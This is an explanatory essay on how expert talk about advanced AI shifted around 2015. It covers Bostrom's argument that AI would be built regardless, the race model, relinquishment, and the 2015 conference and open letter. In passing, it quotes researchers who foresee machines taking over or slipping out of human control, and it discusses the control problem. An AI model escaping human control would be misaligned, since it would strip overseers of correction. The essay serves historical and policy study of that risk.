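# The 2015 shift from whether to when in expert discussion of advanced AI

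## What the claimed shift is, and how experts spoke before it

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. From the mid-1970s until the early 2010s, few scientists who built AI systems discussed either one as a practical prospect, but around 2015 many of them started to. According to a common account, experts stopped asking whether anyone would or should build advanced AI and began asking when it would arrive and how to make it safe.

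Participants were already describing a turning point before the year ended. In December, Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had worried about safety when the year began, "but that all changed quickly." Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico, two open letters, a $10 million gift from Elon Musk and the launch of the research company OpenAI. Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already identified the Puerto Rico conference as the turning point in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), published that July. MIRI works on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. By Soares's count, fewer than five people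 had worked on that problem full-time a year earlier. He arrived at the conference expecting to argue with people who doubted that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, and found them agreeing that there was work to do.

Both writers had reasons to see a turning point. FLI had organised the conference, and Soares's post went up the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser. Their accounts are good evidence of the mood at the conference but weaker evidence about the field. Staff at GiveWell, a funder, also attended but were a little less involved. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) similarly reports that mainstream computer scientists had paid these risks limited attention before the first open letter. The staff had begun their own inquiry by trying to find out why.

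The shift Conn described is narrower than the common account, though, because it is a change in worry about safety rather than in belief that advanced AI is coming. At a symposium that December, Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant. Neither wanted to spend time on a possibility they thought so distant. Conn still found that the panelists disagreed mostly about "when we should start working on AI safety, not if it should happen." Someone could change their mind about whether and when to work on safety without changing their mind about whether anyone will build AGI.

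### Four questions

Part of the trouble is that "whether" can stand for several questions about advanced AI: whether people can build it, whether they will, and whether they should. Asking "when" only makes sense to someone who has answered yes to the first two, at least provisionally.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, took a position on whether people would build an ultraintelligent machine, when they would, and whether they should. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

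In 1998 he wrote a short autobiographical note, in the third person, for an award ceremony. The filmmaker James Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant, and Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, prints the passage. Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction." He also thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over." He had reversed himself on whether people should build the machine while becoming, if anything, more certain that they would. (Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, so it can't have influenced anyone at the time.)

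Knowing a lot about computers helps much more in judging whether people can build advanced AI than whether they will, which depends on money, rivalry between states, and how far societies ever steer technology. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. They are discussing whether AGI would transform society, but their argument seems to apply also to whether it will be built. An AI researcher who says that AGI is inevitable is making a historical and political prediction, which technical expertise only partly covers.

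### Three claims in one

People who describe a shift "from whether to when" are usually making three claims at once:

1. Experts came to treat advanced AI as coming. In the strong version they adopted a presumption of inevitability: they took it as settled that someone would build advanced AI, and left only the timing and manner open.
2. Identifiable events caused this, above all the book, the conference, the letters and the money of 2014 and 2015.
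3. The change narrowed what people worked on. Effort went to alignment, and little went to slowing AI development or to relinquishment, meaning a deliberate decision not to develop a technology at all.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Researchers might have changed their minds because image recognition started working, and the conference might have been a result of that change. Or the events might have affected funding and reputations without changing anyone's beliefs about whether AGI would arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that the programme still included a panel asking of human-level AI "will it happen, and if so, when?" And people might have neglected slowing AI for reasons unrelated to inevitability, such as thinking it premature or liking the technology.

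Assessing the first claim also requires knowing what experts assumed before 2015. If they already expected advanced AI to come eventually, the events can't have changed their views as much.

### Early forecasts and the long silence

The field's founders freely discussed when advanced AI would arrive. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Though his date moved later, he stayed confident that it would happen. He had already called it odds-on within a century in 1959. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

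Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, collected these predictions and tracked many of them to their original sources. He thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated how much of it there was. In 1960, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." People still quote this as a cautionary tale, but in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in much manual and face-to-face work. In the most embarrassing quotation of the period, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation comes from a 1970 magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied having said it.

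Even so, AI researchers remembered the failure. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, the survey term for machines that can do most or all human work) as a medium-term possibility. AI had a second commercial boom in the early 1980s, but people were excited about "expert systems," programs that did one specialised job such as configuring computer orders. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, and 59 percent said within 50 years. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, a gap consistent with the lack of discussion.

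Silence is hard to interpret, and his study was short and relied partly on skim-reading. But in the remarks he did find from the quiet decades, people don't seem to be debating whether human-level AI would arrive. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years." That implies he thought people could build it, and he seems to have expected that they would, though he didn't commit to a date and his range was too wide to plan around.

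Bolder talk moved to the edges of the field. About 70 percent of the individual forecasts in one collection that Muehlhauser examined come from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Such people often wrote as if advanced AI were inevitable. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Muehlhauser had posted earlier under the pseudonym lukeprog (2012), includes a timeline that quotes a 1966 book by the writer C. Maxwell Cade. Cade argued that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would rise to world domination, and that this alone guaranteed that someone would try to build one. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence and that "we have very little choice" but to rush toward them anyway. The case for giving up machines is older. In 1863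 the novelist Samuel Butler proposed "war to the death" against them, with no exceptions.

Respectable scientists mostly kept their distance from these ideas. Burden and colleagues (2023) recall in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the astronomer Martin Rees placed the two best-known prophets of a technological "singularity," Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe." Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival date and risks of AGI to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers."

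### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The best single record of established researchers' views before the shift comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures," wording that already leaned toward reassurance. The panel met in person in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

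In an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion," Good's term for what happens when machines start designing better machines. Panelists were also sceptical of a coming singularity and of any large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these fears suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to shorter-term problems.

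The same panelists shared a sense that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" and estimate how likely one was. FLI's allies would ask for much the same things in 2015, so the demand for safety research was not new. But the panel lacked urgency. Horvitz and Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, because their field was moving fast. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

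The panel's members specifically doubted that machines would improve themselves explosively and escape control. The interim report contains no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, and no view on whether anyone will build it or should. It is a summary by two co-chairs and includes no tally of opinions, so readers can't tell how many panelists dissented. Still, it doesn't fit well with the idea that experts spent the years before 2015 arguing about "whether." Experts seem mostly to have regarded the subject as remote and as something outsiders worried about.

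### The organisations and the events

Between 2000 and 2014 a few small institutes took the subject more seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, intending to build a safe self-improving AI themselves. The institute later turned from hastening advanced AI to studying its dangers, and took its present name in 2013. It had revenue of about $1.2 million in 2014 and a research team of three in mid-2015. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI, and its budget was about $1 million a year by 2013. FLI, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was still run by volunteers when it held the Puerto Rico conference.

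The fourth organisation, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), is a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It co-funded the 2015 grants and later became a major supporter of AI safety work. The circle of people involved was small. Muehlhauser, whose history of forecasts is one of the main sources on the silent decades, ran MIRI before he joined GiveWell as an analyst. Many of those who wrote the early accounts of the shift had helped to bring about, or pay for, the events they described.

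Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The exact day of the first open letter comes from Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and the details of FLI's gift, grants and second letter come from Conn (2015), *2015*.

- **January 26, 2014:** Google announces that it has bought DeepMind, and sets up an AI ethics board.
- **March–May 2014:** Tegmark and others found FLI.
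- **July–September 2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **Autumn 2014:** Stanford University launches its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.
- **October 2014:** Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat."
- **December 2, 2014:** The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race.
- **January 2–5, 2015:** FLI holds its conference in Puerto Rico.
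- **January 11, 2015:** FLI announces the open letter on robust and beneficial AI.
- **January 2015:** Musk gives FLI $10 million for research grants.
- **January 28, 2015:** Bill Gates voices concern about superintelligence in a public question session on Reddit.
- **February 25, 2015:** Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, blogs that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.
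- **July 1, 2015:** FLI names 37 research teams that will receive grants.
- **July 2015:** FLI publishes a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- **August 2015:** Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million to the grants and publishes its report on AI risk.
- **December 2015:** The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence launches.
- **December 11, 2015:** Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI.

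Six of these entries predate the conference, and at least one speaker thought opinion had already shifted by then. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, gave a talk in Puerto Rico with a slide headed "Change in Perception." Selman said in *Intelligence Explosion* that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later he saw a different sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers," and progress that seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He told the conference that more of his colleagues now saw human-level AI as approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this."

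## The argument that advanced AI would be built regardless

One argument available to Selman's colleagues would have shortened their list of options, because it implies that someone will build advanced AI whatever any particular scientist or government decides. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, supplied most of its parts, though he never set them out in quite this order:

1. Advanced AI is possible.
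2. Unless scientific and technological research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is possible.
3. Research will not effectively cease.
4. So someone will eventually build advanced AI, and people's influence lies in the order in which technologies arrive and the care with which they develop them.

The premises are all respectable. But the conclusion contains no date, and it is easy to take more from it than Bostrom put in.

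### Bostrom's version

The premise about research is what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, and he brings it up while arguing against fatalism. Suppose a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because its results might one day be dangerous. Researchers will object, Bostrom predicts, that this is futile: if a technology is feasible, somebody somewhere will develop it. He points out that researchers almost never make this objection when a policymaker offers to increase their funding, though it should apply equally. (If scientists abroad will do the work anyway, the government could save its money.)

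Bias or national self-interest might explain the double standard. But even someone who cares about all countries equally might want their own to develop a technology that gives it a small benefit and does greater harm to everyone else, if they are sure the harm will happen anyway. In Bostrom's parody, a scientist announces that a device will soon destroy the world and adds, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!"

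For the sake of argument, Bostrom grants the strong conjecture behind the futility objection: if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease," then sooner or later people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology." He thinks the objection still fails, and gives two reasons why steering technological development could be worthwhile. Research might in fact cease, a possibility he considers especially relevant where humanity's survival is at stake. And even if a technology is certain to arrive, funders and governments can affect when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which matter.

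Bostrom does seem to find the conjecture plausible, though. In *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), he explained how a neglected capability might arrive anyway. Researchers might stumble on an indirect route to it, or general advances in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would succeed. He also described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a capability that was within their reach, even though they kept doing science. A permanent worldwide refusal to build superintelligence would be a counterexample of the second kind. Bostrom added that people who obtain a capability need not use it, and that one could accept the conjecture and still believe that a rerun of human history might have skipped the Industrial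 Revolution.

Bostrom was just as careful about dates. In his preface, he denies that the argument requires humanity to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence." He thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive within the century and said that nobody could predict the time with any precision. Critics often missed this, and two years later Dafoe and Russell (2016) quoted the preface to correct one of them in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom's argument requires that the control problem, his name for the problem of controlling what a superintelligence would do, be hard enough that people should start on it early, and even someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 could agree with that.

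### Differential technological development

If people can affect when technologies arrive, they might try to develop them in a safer order. Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, they would "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies," particularly those that threaten human survival, and accelerate technologies that protect against such threats.

Superintelligence would be both dangerous and protective, which makes it hard to decide whether to hurry or delay it. Bostrom thought that a well-controlled superintelligence could reduce the risks from advanced nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not reduce the risks from superintelligence. That is a reason to want superintelligence first, and perhaps to hurry it. But he also gave "quite strong reasons" to expect superintelligence to become less risky over several decades. Researchers had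 found most of their best ideas about the control problem in the previous ten years or so, and might find many more. Societies might also get better at cooperating.

Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time people spend in some condition. A step risk comes with a single transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He judged the existing state risks to be fairly low, so a ten-year delay would add little danger and might allow much more preparation for the dangerous step. This favours slowing down, at least from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which gives future people the same weight as those now alive. He thought the case for speed was stronger from the perspective of existing people, since by default nearly all of them will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence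 might prevent that.

*Superintelligence* therefore contains a serious argument for delay, but much less on who should carry it out and how. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a generally admiring review, Brundage (2015) called the principle "hard to disagree with" but found little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down. Existential risk scholars Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were later more critical. In a passage that appears in *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*, they argued that writers in this tradition tend to dismiss stopping a technology as infeasible and propose differential development instead, without fully explaining why it would be more tractable than a ban or moratorium.

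This seems right about the half of the principle that concerns holding back dangerous technologies, which takes much the same cooperation and monitoring as banning them. Speeding up protective technologies takes only a willing funder and some researchers. In 2015, a small group with a few million dollars could pay for work on the control problem without anybody's permission, but it couldn't slow down Google. People who accepted the whole principle would thus have had a practical reason to focus on speeding up protective technologies, even if they had never believed that slowing dangerous ones was futile.

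### The race model

Competition among several developers makes both halves harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation, which Bostrom summarised in his 2014 book.

In one model of AI development, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which combines skill and luck, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (a perfectly safe AI). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team therefore has a reason to take fewer precautions than the others, and in equilibrium none of them takes any.

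A gap in capability helps. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly the payoff it can expect from winning. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard is content to lose as long as

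s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises that level to 0.4.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information about how the teams compare also makes the race more dangerous on average. A leader who knows it is well ahead can take fewer risks, but teams that know they are close together take more, and the second effect is larger. Bostrom concluded that merging competing projects and giving rivals a stake in each other's success would help, and he thought collaboration would also reduce haste.

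The model shows how carelessly people might build AI if they are racing to build it. It can't show that they will race, because its teams choose only how many precautions to take. They can't stay out of the race, and no government can stop it. Anyone who cited the model as evidence that development is unstoppable would be mistaking an assumption for a result.

People can also race to build a technology in large part because they believe somebody else will build it. Bostrom observes that the Allies would probably have taken longer to build the atomic bomb if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

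### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had accepted that machines might surpass people and drawn the opposite conclusion. In his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that small groups could misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves.

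Joy considered building defences but thought they wouldn't work. In *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas quotes Joy's conclusion: "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment." Joy had in mind something like the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, backed by inspections and by scientists who would refuse to do dangerous work. He knew that verification would be difficult, but he treated whether to build these technologies as an open question and put it to the people building them.

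By 2015, relinquishment had a poor reputation among people who studied AI risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and judged that relinquishment wasn't viable, because nobody had ever permanently given up a general-purpose technology resembling AGI. They viewed regulation more favorably, since states had regulated many technologies internationally and an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they weren't sure which form of regulation would work.

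The historical objection is weaker than it looks. Very few technologies are as general as AGI would be, so the lack of any successes may only reflect how few cases there have been. The objection also applies to giving up AGI permanently, and has little bearing on a delay of ten or thirty years, which Bostrom's own reasoning about preparation recommends.

### How well the premises hold up

The argument's safest premise in 2015 was probably that advanced AI, or at least AGI, is possible. Human brains already do what an AGI would do, and nothing in known physics seems to prevent machines from doing it too. It was less certain that superintelligence is possible. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, who suggested that AI research might hit "a kind of wall" because of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Computers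 would then become about as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge, but not much smarter. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

Dafoe and Russell warn against relying on advanced AI being impossible. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine," and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction. This is a good reason to distrust confident denials from eminent scientists, but it is little evidence that any particular technology will work, since many ideas that scientists dismissed were never vindicated.

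The completion conjecture is difficult to test because a technology that hasn't been built may still be built later. Since the conjecture holds only over an unlimited period, it also gives very little help to someone planning for the next thirty years. The blog essay *On Inevitability* (2026) compares the step from "eventually" to "now" to reasoning that since I am going to die someday, I may as well die today. A useful version would have to say that AGI is inevitable within some number of years, which is a forecast, and Bostrom's conjecture doesn't support any particular forecast.

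The claim that research will not cease is also ambiguous. If it means that science as a whole will continue, it is very plausible, barring a catastrophe. But the argument then depends entirely on the conjecture, which must imply that people will build AI even if they decide to stop AI research and continue all other research. If the claim means that AI research will continue, the argument depends very little on the conjecture, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether people will stop AI research.

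The best reason to think advanced AI would be built regardless is competition. Cremer and Kemp describe a view called military-economic adaptationism, which holds that rivalry between states and firms selects for technologies that confer an advantage, so someone will almost certainly build any technology that confers a large one. This view is more careful than the idea that technology has a momentum of its own. It also predicts that competitors will rarely pass up a powerful technology, which can be checked against history.

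Maas looked for cases where governments gave up powerful technologies, and found more than most people would expect. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust," weapons that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

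His cases of long delay bear most directly on timing. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In AI, Maas suggests, early hardware and funding favoured approaches based on symbols and logic, which may have held back neural networks by decades. If so, when modern AI arrived depended partly on accident.

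Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. Katja Grace made a related point in her 2022 case for slowing AI. By his own account, Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation. Because he was searching for restraint, the list doesn't show how often competitors went ahead. Several cases look more like good engineering judgment than restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were dangerous, but governments may have dropped them mainly because they were expensive. Still, Maas thinks that in a few cases actors held back because of moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure, and even a few show that technical failure isn't the only thing that stops a technology.

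### Two cases from biology

Biologists have twice publicly paused to consider whether to use a new technique. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. Competing laboratories largely complied.

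The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The safeguards for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The group also thought researchers should hold off on a few experiments entirely. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next several years as the feared accidents did not occur.

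The pause slowed the research only briefly, and the participants at Asilomar never seriously considered giving up recombinant DNA. Someone who believed the argument for inevitability could even cite Asilomar as support, since the technology went ahead and the scientists affected only its timing and safety. But Asilomar does not fit well with the objection that pausing is futile, because the scientists who paused did not simply hand the work to less scrupulous rivals, and they used the time to design precautions that they then followed.

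In the second case biologists asked more directly whether they should proceed. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it practical to change the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit and pass on. In late January, about three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, a group that included Berg met in Napa, California. In a paper in *Science* that spring, its members strongly discouraged any attempt to use CRISPR on embryos meant for pregnancy while scientists and the public discussed the technique. Another group argued in *Nature* that researchers should hold off even on laboratory work. The argument became more urgent in April, when a team in Guangzhou reported that it had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies.

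In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers concluded that basic research should continue, but that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement that it was appropriate. They left open whether that agreement would ever be reached.

Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Most scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and dozens of countries still prohibit the practice. The case may seem to support the completion conjecture, since the capability existed and somebody used it, but hardly anyone concluded that the rest of the world might as well begin editing embryos too.

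### Whether AI is harder to restrain

Defenders of the original argument can reply that AI is much harder to restrain than either of these techniques. Maas partly agrees. States and firms have more easily abandoned a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

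The clearest difference between AI and recombinant DNA is commercial value. When biologists met at Asilomar, almost nobody had a financial stake in recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first major company based on it, opened the following year. By 2015 Google and Facebook were already making money from machine learning, and each improvement could fund the next. A general pause would have cost them profits immediately, whereas the Asilomar scientists mostly gave up time and credit for being first.

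Military value matters too, though history is less one-sided on this than the reply suggests. Nuclear weapons have as much military value as anything, yet most of the states that considered building them decided against it. Unfortunately, non-proliferation only limits how many countries have a weapon that already exists, and if Bostrom is right about superintelligence, the first one could be the catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues on these grounds that a halt would have to be enforced worldwide. Gene editing is a limited precedent for the same reason, since the world easily survived He Jiankui's violation but might not survive a comparable one involving superintelligence.

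Rivals can also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after Asilomar, and secretly expanded its own programme. In 2014 AI looked even easier to hide than biological weapons, because it might have needed only an idea, which inspectors cannot detect. Bostrom thought an unexpected conceptual breakthrough was always possible.

This part of the reply no longer holds up well, though that could change. Developers of the most advanced systems came to rely on enormous quantities of specialised chips, and some steps in making those chips depend on a single company. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concludes that states could probably find and monitor all the relevant facilities. *On Inevitability* notes that advancing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars and questions how something so centralised can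 be inevitable. Local bans would still be weak, since developers can generally get around them by moving, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out. But a few governments acting together could target the hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a regime in which they would track chip production and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.

Concealment could become easier again if researchers found ways to get the same results from fewer chips. For this reason, the proposed international agreement would restrict some AI research as well as the chips. Its drafters think better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware, and they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers or that it would be morally acceptable to try. Their position is fairly close to what Joy proposed in 2000.

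## What the meetings and open letters of 2015 said

Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked together on the race model, both attended the Puerto Rico conference, so anyone there who wanted to argue that somebody would build advanced AI regardless could have consulted them. But FLI and its allies rarely made that argument in the documents they published in 2015. They usually made the much weaker claim that researchers might succeed in building human-level AI, and argued that it made sense to prepare in case they did.

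### The people and the programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the conference, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from January 2 to 5. FLI lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee. Five of them worked for Google or Microsoft, including the three founders of DeepMind. The others included Tegmark, Selman and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook. FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provided money and organisational help.

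The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Roughly 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at first declined to release a complete list. FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of about 75 people. At least eleven worked at Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and a senior manager for public policy. FHI and MIRI together sent about as many. Most of the rest were academics in computer science, economics, philosophy and law, along with Musk and a few investors. One law professor had recently left a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission, but apparently nobody on the list was serving in government at the time.

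This was a good group to ask how to build AI safely, but it would have been more awkward to ask whether some of the guests should stop building it.

The programme had four themes: the economy, law and ethics, the creation of human-level AI, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The session on the second morning was titled "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", which seems to assume that someone will create it, but the prompt underneath left that open with the question "will it happen, and if so, when?" The prompt also covered possible routes, such as ordinary engineering or whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave one of the short talks. The organisers told the panel to leave ethics, and what would happen afterwards, until the 4 p.m. session.

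Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that later session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organisers asked what people could do now "to maximize the probability of a positive outcome," and whether "friendly AI," meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, was possible, feasible or likely. On the last morning, lawyers took up the question "How should legislation be improved to best protect the AI industry and consumers?" Much of the organisers' prompt concerned liability. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes.

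So the organisers treated whether and when anyone would build human-level AI as open questions. They scheduled no session on whether anyone should build it, and the closest item was a line about the legal framework for military systems. But the programme lists only what the organisers planned. The guests also had two afternoons of breakout sessions on the beach, and because of the confidentiality rule, there is no public record of most of what they said there.

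Some speakers let FLI publish their slides. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), gave the overview talk on human-level AI. Scott Alexander quotes it in his May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Sutton saw "certainly a significant chance within all of our expected lifetimes" that people would create human-level AI. He hedged about whether it would arrive, but was certain about what would follow. He expected that the machines would not be under human control and that "inevitably, conventional humans will be less important." He wanted legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure this turned out well.

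### What the signatories agreed to

FLI announced its open letter a week after the guests left. FLI's founders and Russell led the work on it, with help from other AI researchers, according to FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Its main factual claim is that there is "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily," and that the effect on society will probably grow. Its main request is for more research on making AI robust and good for society, so that systems "do what we want them to do."

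The letter is mild. It contains no date or forecast for human-level AI and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The words "risk," "danger" and "safety" don't appear, and the closest substitute is "potential pitfalls." The signatories don't ask anyone to slow, regulate or prohibit anything. A journalist at Popular Science called the document "a pretty bloodless affair" and was furious with news outlets that had presented it as a warning of doom.

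The signatories assumed that AI research would continue. They described a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a capability becomes commercially valuable, "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money," which attracts investment and leads to further improvements. The same commercial pressure makes AI harder to restrain than recombinant DNA was. The signatories also recommended working on the social benefits of AI in addition to making it more capable, so anyone who signed was endorsing more capable AI.

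But the AI in question was mostly speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and driverless cars, and hardly anybody in 2015 wanted to stop work on those. A person could sign the letter while believing that AGI was impossible, or even that nobody should ever build it.

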